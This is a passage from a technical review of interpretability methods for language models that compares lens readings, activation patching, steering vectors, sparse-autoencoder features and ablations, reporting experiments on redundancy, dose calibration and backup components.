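A lens uses the model's own final step to turn an intermediate activation into scores for words, and it needs no labelled examples of the variable. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies that step directly. Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the activation by a matrix recording how small changes at that layer alter the last layer on average. Although this lens reflects effects on later computation, a large change in its reading does not necessarily mean a large influence on the answer.

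Mazaheri tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contained a table matching four languages to arbitrary symbols, followed by a short passage and a question. In the main condition, the question asked for the symbol that matched the passage's language, so the model had to identify the language and look it up in the table. He patched in activations from a donor prompt whose passage was in another language. If the patch transferred the language and the model looked it up in the original prompt's table, the model should wrongly answer with that table's symbol for the donor language. This symbol did not occur anywhere in the donor prompt.

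At layer 39, he patched the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block, and the contribution of a single head. These patches moved the lens reading towards the donor's language by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 respectively. On this logarithmic scale, an increase of 1 means that roughly a tenth as many words outrank the language's name. The predicted symbol's lead over the other wrong symbols increased by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. The shifts in the lens reading were within 12% of one another, but the effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. When the model had to choose among the four symbols, patching the residual stream produced the predicted one in 29 of 80 pairs. Patching the attention output did so once, and patching the head never did.

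A plausible reason is that the residual-stream patch replaces everything the model has accumulated by layer 39 at those positions, while the other patches leave most of the original content in place. A lens tuned to the name of a language would miss much of that difference.

The lens reading was weakly correlated with the effect across individual trials (+0.27, +0.18 and +0.08), and two of the three correlations were distinguishable from zero. Removing the direction that the lens measured from the patched residual stream at layers 39 and 42 lowered the rate of predicted wrong answers by 19% to 46%, while removing a random direction of matched size at layer 39 had almost no effect. A change in the lens reading can therefore help identify a component worth testing, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how much the component matters.

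The same experiments show that the amount of information a component moves depends on the task. In a control condition, the prompt had the same table and passage, but the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, so the model did not need to know the language. The shared linear probe could still identify the language 57.5% of the time, more than six times the floor. But patching showed that the attention block at layer 39 carried 16.5 times as much language information to the end of the prompt when the task required it as in the control (+1.610 against +0.098 on the logarithmic scale).

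On the control prompts alone, probing could suggest that the model had the language available, and patching could suggest that the attention block hardly mattered. Both tests should therefore use prompts that require the variable. But the 16.5-fold difference is in lens readings, so Mazaheri's warning applies to it too. It measures how much readable information arrives, and the effect on the answer may have changed by a larger or smaller factor.

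### A variable that is readable but does not move the choice

The failure in *Representation Without Control* has a different explanation from the discriminant's. The paper's direction is a mean difference, the kind that Sadeghi and Becker would expect to steer well, but it did not control how much risk the model took.

The experiment asked the model for a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. An activation one standard deviation further along the direction went with a wager 84 francs higher. After accounting for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and similar features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in activation along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers. The kind of prompt had apparently influenced both the activation and the wager.

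Steering gave no sign of control either. Pushing towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, but pushing towards "paper" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero every time. If the direction controlled the wager, one push should have raised it and the other lowered it.

The direction did affect answers about whether a gain or loss was realised or on paper. Steering one way raised the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated their instructions by mistake, so it is weak evidence that a component could be a readout for one endpoint and a partial controller for another. The wager result covers only one layer and one token position in Gemma 3 4B.

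### Vectors that steer but that a lens cannot read

The opposite case also occurs. A function vector is the average activation after a few correct worked examples of a task, minus the average activation without examples. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Nadaf extracted such vectors for 12 tasks in 6 models and tested whether the logit lens could find the correct answer in the unsteered model. He counted a method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%.

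Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations. Steering alone succeeded in 10, and the lens alone in 3. The clearest example of steering succeeding where the lens failed was naming a country's capital in Llama-3.1-8B. With the function vector added at layer 4, the model was right 88.0% of the time. Without the vector, the correct answer was among the lens's top ten words no more than 5.6% of the time at any layer.

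Part of the gap came from the lens being weak. A nonlinear probe that passed its control task recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, including the capitals, where its top-ten accuracy was 39.6%. The other 5 remained unreadable. Nadaf's lens with a correction fitted to each layer closed only 1 of 14 gaps. The paper does not reconcile this count of 14 with the 10 in its main comparison.

These results can be reconciled because the lens and the vector concern different variables. The lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas the vector seems to carry the instruction to name a capital. The model may not have computed the answer yet at layer 4. A probe for whether the prompt included worked examples might well succeed, since the vector is defined as the average difference between prompts with and without them.

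A failed decoding test can rule out only that a component carries the variable tested, and only to the extent that the probes could detect that variable. For example, a researcher who tests an early component only for the final answer may discard a controller that carries the instruction.

### Input features and output features

A sparse autoencoder explicitly separates reading from steering by giving each learned feature two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction of the model's activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an autoencoder as a collection of linear probes without labels. On that view, the encoder vector is the probe, while feature steering pushes along the decoder vector. Texts that strongly activate a feature therefore show what the encoder detects, but not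 necessarily what the decoder does to the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which mainly affect the text it produces. They apply the logit lens to each decoder vector to get a list of 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the listed tokens become:

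output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability are those of the highest-ranked token on the list.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Weak amplification had no visible effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of variants of "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

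Few of the 100 features chosen at random from each layer of two Gemma models had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both.

Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. With a cut-off of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random did not help. On a published steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times higher than earlier results for sparse autoencoders. Some of this gain came from differences in how they ran the benchmark, because their unfiltered features also beat the earlier scores. The best cut-off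 multiplied their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

An input feature can still affect the model's output, so it is not necessarily a readout in the sense used here. When the "primary" feature made the model write "school", the model was continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature had changed the output through later layers, but its output score was near zero because the score measured only the promotion of "primary" itself. A middle-layer feature that affected refusal without promoting its own listed tokens could also score near zero. A low output score therefore justifies calling a feature a readout only if the behaviour being studied is producing those tokens. For any other behaviour, the researcher has to intervene on the feature and measure that behaviour directly.

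## Intervening in both directions at comparable strengths

Setting a neuron's activation to zero, doubling it and replacing it with its value from another prompt are different experiments. The same size of change can barely affect the text when applied to one neuron and make it incoherent when applied to another. A fair test therefore combines several interventions and measures their strength on a common scale.

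### What removing, adding, reversing and swapping show

Take the film-review direction at layer 10 again, with the log-odds of "yes" as the endpoint.

Removing the component on favourable reviews tests necessity. If the log-odds fall sharply, the rest of the model could not make up for the loss. If they stay the same, the component was not necessary for the behaviour on those prompts.

Adding the direction on unfavourable reviews tests sufficiency, meaning whether changing the component can produce "yes" when the rest of the input suggests "no". Success shows that the component can change the answer, but not that it normally does.

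Reversing the sign of the push tests whether its direction matters. If pushes in both directions raise the endpoint, as they did for the wagers in *Representation Without Control*, the cause is more likely a general disturbance than control. Reversal also differs from removal because it can take the component past zero. If the component's value is 1, removal takes it to 0, but a reversed push of 2 takes it to −1, which may be outside its normal range.

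Swapping copies the component's value from a favourable review to an unfavourable one, and vice versa. Both values come from the model itself, so the change is a natural size. But the copied value also carries over any other difference between the two prompts.

Researchers need to try both swaps because a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose the model outputs "yes" whenever at least one of two components, a and b, is on. Copying an "on" value of a into a prompt where both are off produces "yes", but copying an "off" value into a prompt where both are on changes nothing. If the model outputs "yes" only when both components are on, copying "off" into a removes the "yes", but copying "on" into a when both are off does not produce it. A researcher who tried only one swap could call the same component essential or irrelevant, depending on which swap they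 tried.

### Choosing what to put in the component's place

The choice of replacement value in an ablation can change the result several-fold. Consider a neuron whose activation is 11 on favourable reviews and 9 on unfavourable ones, and suppose that each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes". With equal numbers of both kinds of review, the changes are:

| Replacement | Favourable review | Unfavourable review |
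|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Average over all reviews (10) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Value from a random review, averaged over many draws | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Value from the opposite review in the pair | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Zeroing the neuron has by far the largest effect, but most of it comes from deleting a constant of about 10 that is the same for every review. The swap shows that the neuron accounts for only 1.0 of the difference in log-odds between the two kinds of review. Zeroing makes more sense for a learned feature that is inactive on most text, because zero is its usual value.

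Replacing the neuron's value with the average, 10, keeps the constant and removes the information about the review, but the neuron never takes that value. Using the value from a random review avoids this problem, although half of the draws come from the same kind of review and change nothing. For every replacement except zero, the changes cancel when averaged over both kinds of review, so the researcher should keep the results for each kind separate.

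### Matching the controls to the intervention

Different matched controls exclude different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
| Another task's direction, at the same length | Any meaningful direction works at this site |
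| Edit of the same size outside the chosen component | Another part of the same activation is responsible |
| Random neurons in the same layer, at the same relative dose | Most neurons in this layer would do the same |

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) combine several such controls in one experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a "hidden bit", 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written the current bit, they edited 16 dimensions of the layer 12 activation to match the opposite bit, leaving the written token unchanged.

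If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state, and the next hidden bit should follow from that state under the task's rules. The predicted bit appeared in 80% of trials under one set of rules and 91% under another. Edits with the same number of dimensions, made in a random part of the activation or outside the chosen 16 dimensions, produced that bit only about 2% of the time.

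To test whether the edit had worked by inserting a ready-made answer, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answers tended to change with the move. They also inserted the activation from a real run in which the next bit conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of trials under the two sets of rules, and the inserted run's continuation in the rest. This is stronger evidence than a changed answer alone, because it shows that later computation uses the edited value as the current state.

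A probe read the hidden bit perfectly in both the original model and one trained only on final answers, because the bit was the written token. The same edit left both models' next bit at chance. That fits a readout, but it may only mean that the models had not learned to apply the rule one step at a time.

Shih and colleagues also blocked parts of the route that carries the edited value forward. Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring the blocked signal brought all of it back. Blocking a matched connection that carried the visible part of the state did almost nothing. Under the second set, blocking any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, but blocking four together removed about 69%. The edit worked under both sets of rules, so the small effect of blocking one connection did not mean that the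 edited value was unimportant.

### Measuring the dose against the residual stream

To compare pushes on different neurons, Liu measures each one against the activation it changes. Every MLP neuron has a fixed vector v, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The intervention adds t extra copies of v to the residual vector r:

r(t) = r + t·v

The number t is the dose, but the same t can be small for one neuron and huge for another because their vectors differ in length. Liu therefore calculates a "coherence budget" B and expresses the dose as a fraction g of it:

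B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

g = t / B

The double bars mean the length of a vector. At t = B, the push is as long as the residual vector. Measuring ‖r‖ takes one run of the model on ordinary text, and ‖v‖ can be computed from its weights.

Because later layers normalise the residual stream, they respond mostly to its direction. The useful quantity is therefore how far the push has turned the residual towards v. Since v usually starts almost perpendicular to r, the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the new residual and v is

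alignment = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

An alignment of 0 means the residual has no component along v, and 1 means it points exactly along v. The formula matched measurements in six models to two decimal places.

For example, if ‖r‖ = 60 and ‖v‖ = 1.5, then B = 40. Suppose the behaviour changes at an alignment of 0.30. Solving for g gives g = 0.30/√(1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.314, which corresponds to a dose of about 12.6. If the text collapses at 1.46B, the average for Llama-3.1-8B, the collapse occurs at a dose of about 58 and an alignment of about 0.83. Doses between about 13 and 58 can therefore change the behaviour while the text remains coherent.

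A researcher who used the same dose of 40 for every neuron would get very different results, even if all the neurons had the same thresholds:

| ‖v‖ | B | Alignment at t = 40 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.32 | The behaviour has just changed |
| 1.5 | 40 | 0.71 | The behaviour has changed and the text is coherent |
| 4.0 | 15 | 0.94 | The text has collapsed |

At a dose of 10, only the neuron with the longest vector would change the behaviour, and the output would stay coherent. The same neuron can therefore look like the worst candidate or the only good one, depending on which fixed dose is used.

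Equal doses in opposite directions may not be equivalent either. If the neuron's normal activity already gives an alignment c₀, the formula becomes

alignment = (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

When the starting alignment c₀ is 0.24, a push of half the budget towards v raises the alignment by 0.37, while an equal push away from v lowers it by 0.50. Researchers therefore need to record the starting alignment and test a range of strengths in each direction.

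Researchers also need to measure text collapse separately for each sign. In one neuron Liu tested, the direction that changed the behaviour did so at about 0.40, and the text was still coherent at the largest doses, around 0.85. The other direction never changed the behaviour, but it produced the collapse that Liu first measured at 0.57, apparently before the behaviour changed at 0.67.

### An arithmetic neuron and a language neuron

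Liu calls the alignment at which the behaviour changes the "trigger" and the alignment at which the text collapses the "ceiling". Coherent control is possible only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu detects collapse mainly by measuring the share of distinct pairs among all neighbouring word pairs in the text. This share drops when a model repeats itself.

The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given a prompt like "3+4=", the model normally returns the sum. The push had no visible effect below an alignment of about 0.3, but above that the model switched to multiplication, answering "3×4=12". The output began to deteriorate at about 0.75, close to the ceiling of about 0.84. The answers could be scored by exact matching, so this result does not depend on another model's judgement.

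A similar push on neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B made the model answer English questions in Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Its trigger was about 0.32 and its ceiling 0.84. Near the ceiling the model still wrote in Chinese, but the text became repetitive, and a metric that only counted Chinese characters would have scored it as a success.

For each of the two neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets. The chosen neurons produced the target behaviour on every prompt, and the random ones never did. However, both chosen neurons worked only when pushed along −v, so they meet only half of the definition of a controller used here.

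The length of the generated text affects the measured trigger. The multiplication answer never appeared before the eighth generated token, whatever the dose, so measuring only the next token would have missed the effect. For the language neuron, an alignment of 0.28 changed the first token, while 0.20 took about 96 tokens to visibly affect half of the prompts. Generating ten tokens would therefore have given a higher trigger for this neuron than generating a hundred.

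The duration of the push also matters. When Liu stopped pushing the arithmetic neuron partway through, the model mostly returned to addition. When the language push stopped, the model mostly continued in Chinese, but this seems to be because of the text it had already written. When the model was given a Chinese opening and no push, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. Output that stays changed after a push ends is therefore only weak evidence that the component has stayed changed.

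### How control can fail, and how well the forecasts worked

Liu describes three ways a neuron can fail to give coherent control. The most obvious is that the text collapses before the behaviour changes. In Gemma-3-4B, the text collapsed at an average of 0.31B (an alignment of about 0.30). In the Llama and Qwen models, the arithmetic and language neurons had only just begun to work at that point. Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension, so a fairly small push in another direction can overwhelm the rest of the activation.

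Raising a neuron's activation may also have too small an effect. Gemma normalises the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much a single neuron can contribute. None of the four neurons Liu tested could move the alignment past 0.19, however high their activation was set. Adding v directly to the residual stream had no such limit. The two methods were equivalent tests in the Llama and Qwen models, but not in Gemma.

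Finally, an intervention may come too late in the model. Changing two neurons near the end of Qwen models had no effect on the behaviour at any strength that left the text coherent, probably because too few layers remained for the change to affect the output. These neurons look like readouts, but changing the same variable in an earlier layer could still affect the behaviour.

These explanations would be more useful if they could predict which neurons will work. Liu made forecasts for 15 new neurons in five models before testing them. For 11 of the 15, Liu correctly predicted whether coherent control was possible, but always guessing "possible" would have been right for 10. Liu therefore puts more weight on the predicted ceilings, which were off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers.

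For the 12 Llama and Qwen neurons with a predicted ceiling, guessing 0.83 every time would have given an average error of about 0.14, the same as Liu's individual predictions. The framework predicts a roughly constant ceiling when doses are measured in units of B, so this result doesn't count against using that scale. But the adjustments for individual neurons and layers added little in this sample. All 15 neurons were linked to safety behaviour, so the forecasts may work differently for neurons linked to arithmetic or language.

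One of the four wrong verdicts supports using calibrated doses. A fixed-size push on a neuron in layer 31 of Llama had produced only broken text, so Liu predicted that the neuron's apparent effect on the behaviour was an artefact. A range of smaller pushes showed a coherent change in one direction, so the effect was real.

Liu concedes that the control rule is close to a definition. Coherent control *means* that the behaviour changes while the text is still coherent, so measuring both thresholds and finding the trigger below the ceiling explains nothing further. The rule is predictive only if both thresholds can be predicted independently of the experiment. The ceiling partly meets this condition, since it is derived from the weights, a run on ordinary text and a constant for the model family. The trigger does not yet meet it. Liu's forecasts used 0.45 for most neurons, but the observed triggers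 ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, and an attempt to predict them from the effects of small pushes failed.

The framework is therefore more convincing as a way to run experiments than as a theory of which neurons control behaviour. A researcher can use B to choose a range of doses, from well below the expected trigger to the point of collapse, without accepting the forecasts.

### Whether the model would naturally reach the steered state

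A push can produce a coherent response even if the component never takes such values by itself. Liu found that neurons' normal activity usually leaves the alignment near zero, so a trigger of 0.3 is probably well outside their natural range. In the worked example, if the neuron's activation normally varied by 2, the dose of 12.6 would be more than six times as large.

Shih and colleagues tested this for function vectors, the steering vectors that can make a model perform a task without worked examples. They used prompts with ten examples of a task followed by a question. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. If steering recreates the state the model reaches with correct examples, then copying that state into the shuffled run should have a similar effect to steering. Steering should also work when the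 vector is only as long as the natural difference between the model's states in the two runs.

They tested one task in each of two models, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. The reference was a patch that replaced the activation at the last token with its value from the correct run, at the chosen layer and every later one. This patch produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The table gives the other effects as a share of the increase it caused in the right answer's log-probability lead over a fixed alternative:

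| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct run | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steer at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector, same length as full strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length as full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Neither natural-sized intervention had much effect, so the full-strength vectors did not work by restoring the model's normal state at that layer and position.

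In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, which suggests that several kinds of structured intervention have a similar effect at that site. As in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a random direction alone would have been too weak a control. It would have made Qwen's vector seem specific to its task, with 0.544 for the vector against 0.175 for the random direction. In Llama, none of the comparison directions came close to the right vector.

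Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector's effect would last after they removed it. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, so they found no sign that the model quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task. When they changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer, the steering effect did not change to match, so the vector was not a general signal for "give the correct answer".

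The negative result has a narrow scope. The experiment tested one layer and task per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and copied the activation at only the last token. The information about the task could have been in earlier tokens, or in later layers that the single patch did not restore, so the result does not show that the function vector is a readout. It does show that the steering effect came from an unusually large push, so claims about the model's normal computation need separate evidence.

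A large push and a natural-looking edit can also produce similar behaviour in different ways. In the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the hidden-bit edit. But at most about 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that carried the hidden bit. Someone who looked only at the success rates could have concluded that both interventions changed the same component.

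### When patching and steering seem to disagree

Patching and steering can give different results even when both concern the same decodable information. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied this in *Decodable but Not Actionable* by giving language models engineering sketches as lists of shapes and coordinates. One task was to name the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. The other was to say whether a sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints to fix its geometry.

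Linear probes identified the relation with macro-F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.72 in all eight models. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives every label equal weight, and guessing among the eight relations would score about 0.125. The models' own answers scored only 0.03 to 0.34, so much of the information was readable from the activations but did not appear in the answers.

In three of the models, Liang and colleagues added noise to the tokens describing one shape and kept the examples where this changed the probe's prediction. They then restored the shape's original activation at one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of these examples, compared with 44% to 58% at the layer where the probe took its input.

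Steering had no comparable success. For the constraint task, the steering vector was the average difference between sketches with enough constraints and sketches with too few. Adding it changed no answers to the intended label at any strength in any of the three models. For the relation task, steering from "no constraint" towards "parallel" changed at most 7.0% of answers to "parallel" at the greatest strength. Random directions changed 0.5% to 8.2%.

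Patching was scored by a probe's prediction and steering by the model's own answer, so these results do not conflict. A restored activation can repair a probe's prediction even if the model never uses that information to answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is only qualitative, and they used patching only for the relation task. A direct comparison would score both interventions by the model's answer on the same task.

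Noise in one shape also changed the probe's prediction for an unrelated pair of shapes in about 35% of the examples. Restoring the activation at layer 4 repaired most of those predictions too, so the repair was not specific to one pair. A full activation contains much more than the relation between two shapes, whereas the steering vector was a single direction shared by every example. Either difference could explain why patching had the larger effect.

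The steering result also depends on the strength of the push. Liang and colleagues used pushes of the same absolute lengths in every model, up to 8, although activations in different models can differ greatly in length. For the relation task at layer 4, the strongest push changed 87.5% of Llama's answers to some other label but only 5% of Qwen's. For the constraint task at the same layer, it changed 99.5% of OLMo's answers and none of Qwen's. In Llama and OLMo, the push was strong enough to change many answers but rarely produced the intended one, which is good evidence against control by that direction. In Qwen, the push may have been too weak, so the lack of an effect doesn't show whether the direction controls the model's answers.

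## When the effect is weak

A push that is too weak, as it may have been in Qwen, is only one possible explanation of a small effect. The component may have little real influence on the behaviour, or the push may have gone along the wrong direction or into the wrong layer. Other components may carry the same information, later components may have cancelled the change, or noise may have distorted the measurement. Each explanation predicts a different outcome for some further experiment:

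| Explanation | Further experiment | Outcome that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat on many new prompts, with matched random edits for comparison | The estimate changes substantially |
| Too low a dose | Raise the dose until the text degrades | An effect appears while the text is still coherent |
| Wrong direction or site | Copy the whole activation from another run, here and in other layers | The copy has a large effect |
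| Redundancy | Remove the component together with others that carry the same variable | The joint effect exceeds the separate effects added together |
| Later compensation | Remove the component and hold later components at their original outputs | The effect grows |
| Little real influence | All of the above, on enough prompts | The effect stays below the smallest size that matters |

An effect can also appear weak because the intervention never ran, so this is worth checking. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a system in which a detector decided when to steer a small model. The detector never triggered on the 2,400 outputs that needed steering, so the steered model behaved exactly like the original. Xun at first logged this as steering that disturbed the model without helping it.

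### Redundancy and later compensation

The simplest example of redundancy has two components and the output

y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

Removing a component here means setting it to 0. When a and b are both 1, removing either one leaves y at 1 because the other is still 1, but removing both lowers y to 0. A researcher who removed one component at a time would classify both as readouts. When a and b are both 0, however, setting either one to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same mismatch for a simplified model with several redundant carriers, where patching one can flip a decision although ablating any one of them does nothing.

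Compensation can give the same removal results. Suppose that y = a + b, where b is a later component that computes b = 1 − a. At a = 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Removing a makes b rise to 1, so y doesn't change. To tell this case from redundancy, a researcher has to remove a while holding b at its original value:

| Intervention | Change in y under redundancy | Change in y under compensation |
|---|---|---|
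| Remove a | 0 | 0 |
| Remove b | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | −1 | −1 |
| Remove a, hold b at its original value | 0 | −1 |

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally write the correct name to the output. They measured the correct name's lead over the wrong one in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Removing all three heads lowered this lead by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29.

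When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, eight other heads, which earlier research had identified as backups, made up for most of the loss by roughly tripling their direct contribution. When they repeated the removal but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, making the total loss about three times the loss from removing the main heads alone. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

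Finding backups that nobody has already identified is harder. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each candidate head before and after removing the main heads, and ranked the candidates by how much that effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. The method was much less accurate elsewhere, with the rank correlation between the growth in effect and separately measured compensation averaging only 0.12 across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism.

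A failed search for backups is weak evidence that none exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a circuit was removed from each of four models, a second search with the same method found almost nothing. The paper notes that a backup could be spread over many connections, or appear only with different data or a different objective.

### Do backups switch on?

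*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components were already opposing the ablated component, so removing it releases them rather than switching them on. For example, a later component b = 1 − a already contributes 0.5 when a is 0.5, whereas a switch would stay at 0 until a fell below some threshold. An ordinary ablation compares only two values of a, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response.

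They therefore varied the signal in steps. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to several values between the natural one (λ = 1) and the one from the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of each later component:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose. A negative slope γ means that the later component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in those components, although another smooth curve might also fit. The high share of opposing components may not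 be typical, because the components were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity.

The same scale shows why different ablations can give different results. The neuron in the earlier example has a value of 11 on favourable reviews and 9 on unfavourable ones. On a favourable review, setting it to its average of 10 corresponds to λ = 0, while setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −10, which is ten times as far from the midpoint as its value on an unfavourable review. Later components that respond in proportion would then change far more than they do in normal use.

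Both kinds of response may occur in the same model. As *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copied tokens became less active. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so losing direct input does not fully explain it.

Whether the backups switch on or were there all along matters less for classifying the original component. If later components always cancel its changes, it has little *total* effect on the behaviour and will be a poor target for steering, even if its direct contribution is large. An explanation of the model's computation still has to include it.

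### Removing fifteen features from GPT-2

Removing components together is informative only if they carry the same variable. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, also studied GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer 9 activations and looked for features specific to each of 16 names. Each name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

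Ablating one of these features lowered the correct name's lead by 0.67 logits on average on prompts where its name was the answer, and barely affected other prompts. The average lead was about 3.7 logits, so each feature had a specific effect equal to about 18% of it. Munigety then removed several features together:

| Features removed | Average lead in logits | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
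| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The joint removal is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant ways to do the task. The top ten features each track a different name. If each affects only its own name and all 16 names are equally common, adding their effects predicts that removing all ten will lower the average lead by 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42 logits. The actual drop was close to that, at 0.39. The model may well have redundancy anyway, since Gong and colleagues found backups for the same task.

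Accuracy stayed high because the correct answer started with a large lead. On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", removing the "Mary" feature still leaves a lead of about 3 logits, and removing the "Tom" and "Jane" features has little effect. A better test of redundancy would remove several carriers of "Mary" on "Mary" prompts. Other carriers could exist, because the 15 features account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder.

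The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the wrong name, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, but ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship in general. Each feature has a small but specific effect, so they are partial controllers.

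### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also compensate through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while amplifying an unrelated learned feature at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while a feature for body positions was amplified. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

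Of Llama-3.3-70B's steered responses, 7.4% included a restart and 3.8% ended with an attempt better than the first. The other four models improved on their first attempt less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

The model can restart without detecting the steering, because an off-topic opening in its own response seems to be enough to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening as though the copy had written it. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded.

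The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the steered model's text under three conditions. The score was 8.7 without an on-topic opening, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 in the text that naturally followed a restart. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process. Zeroing 26 learned features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing matched random features did not.

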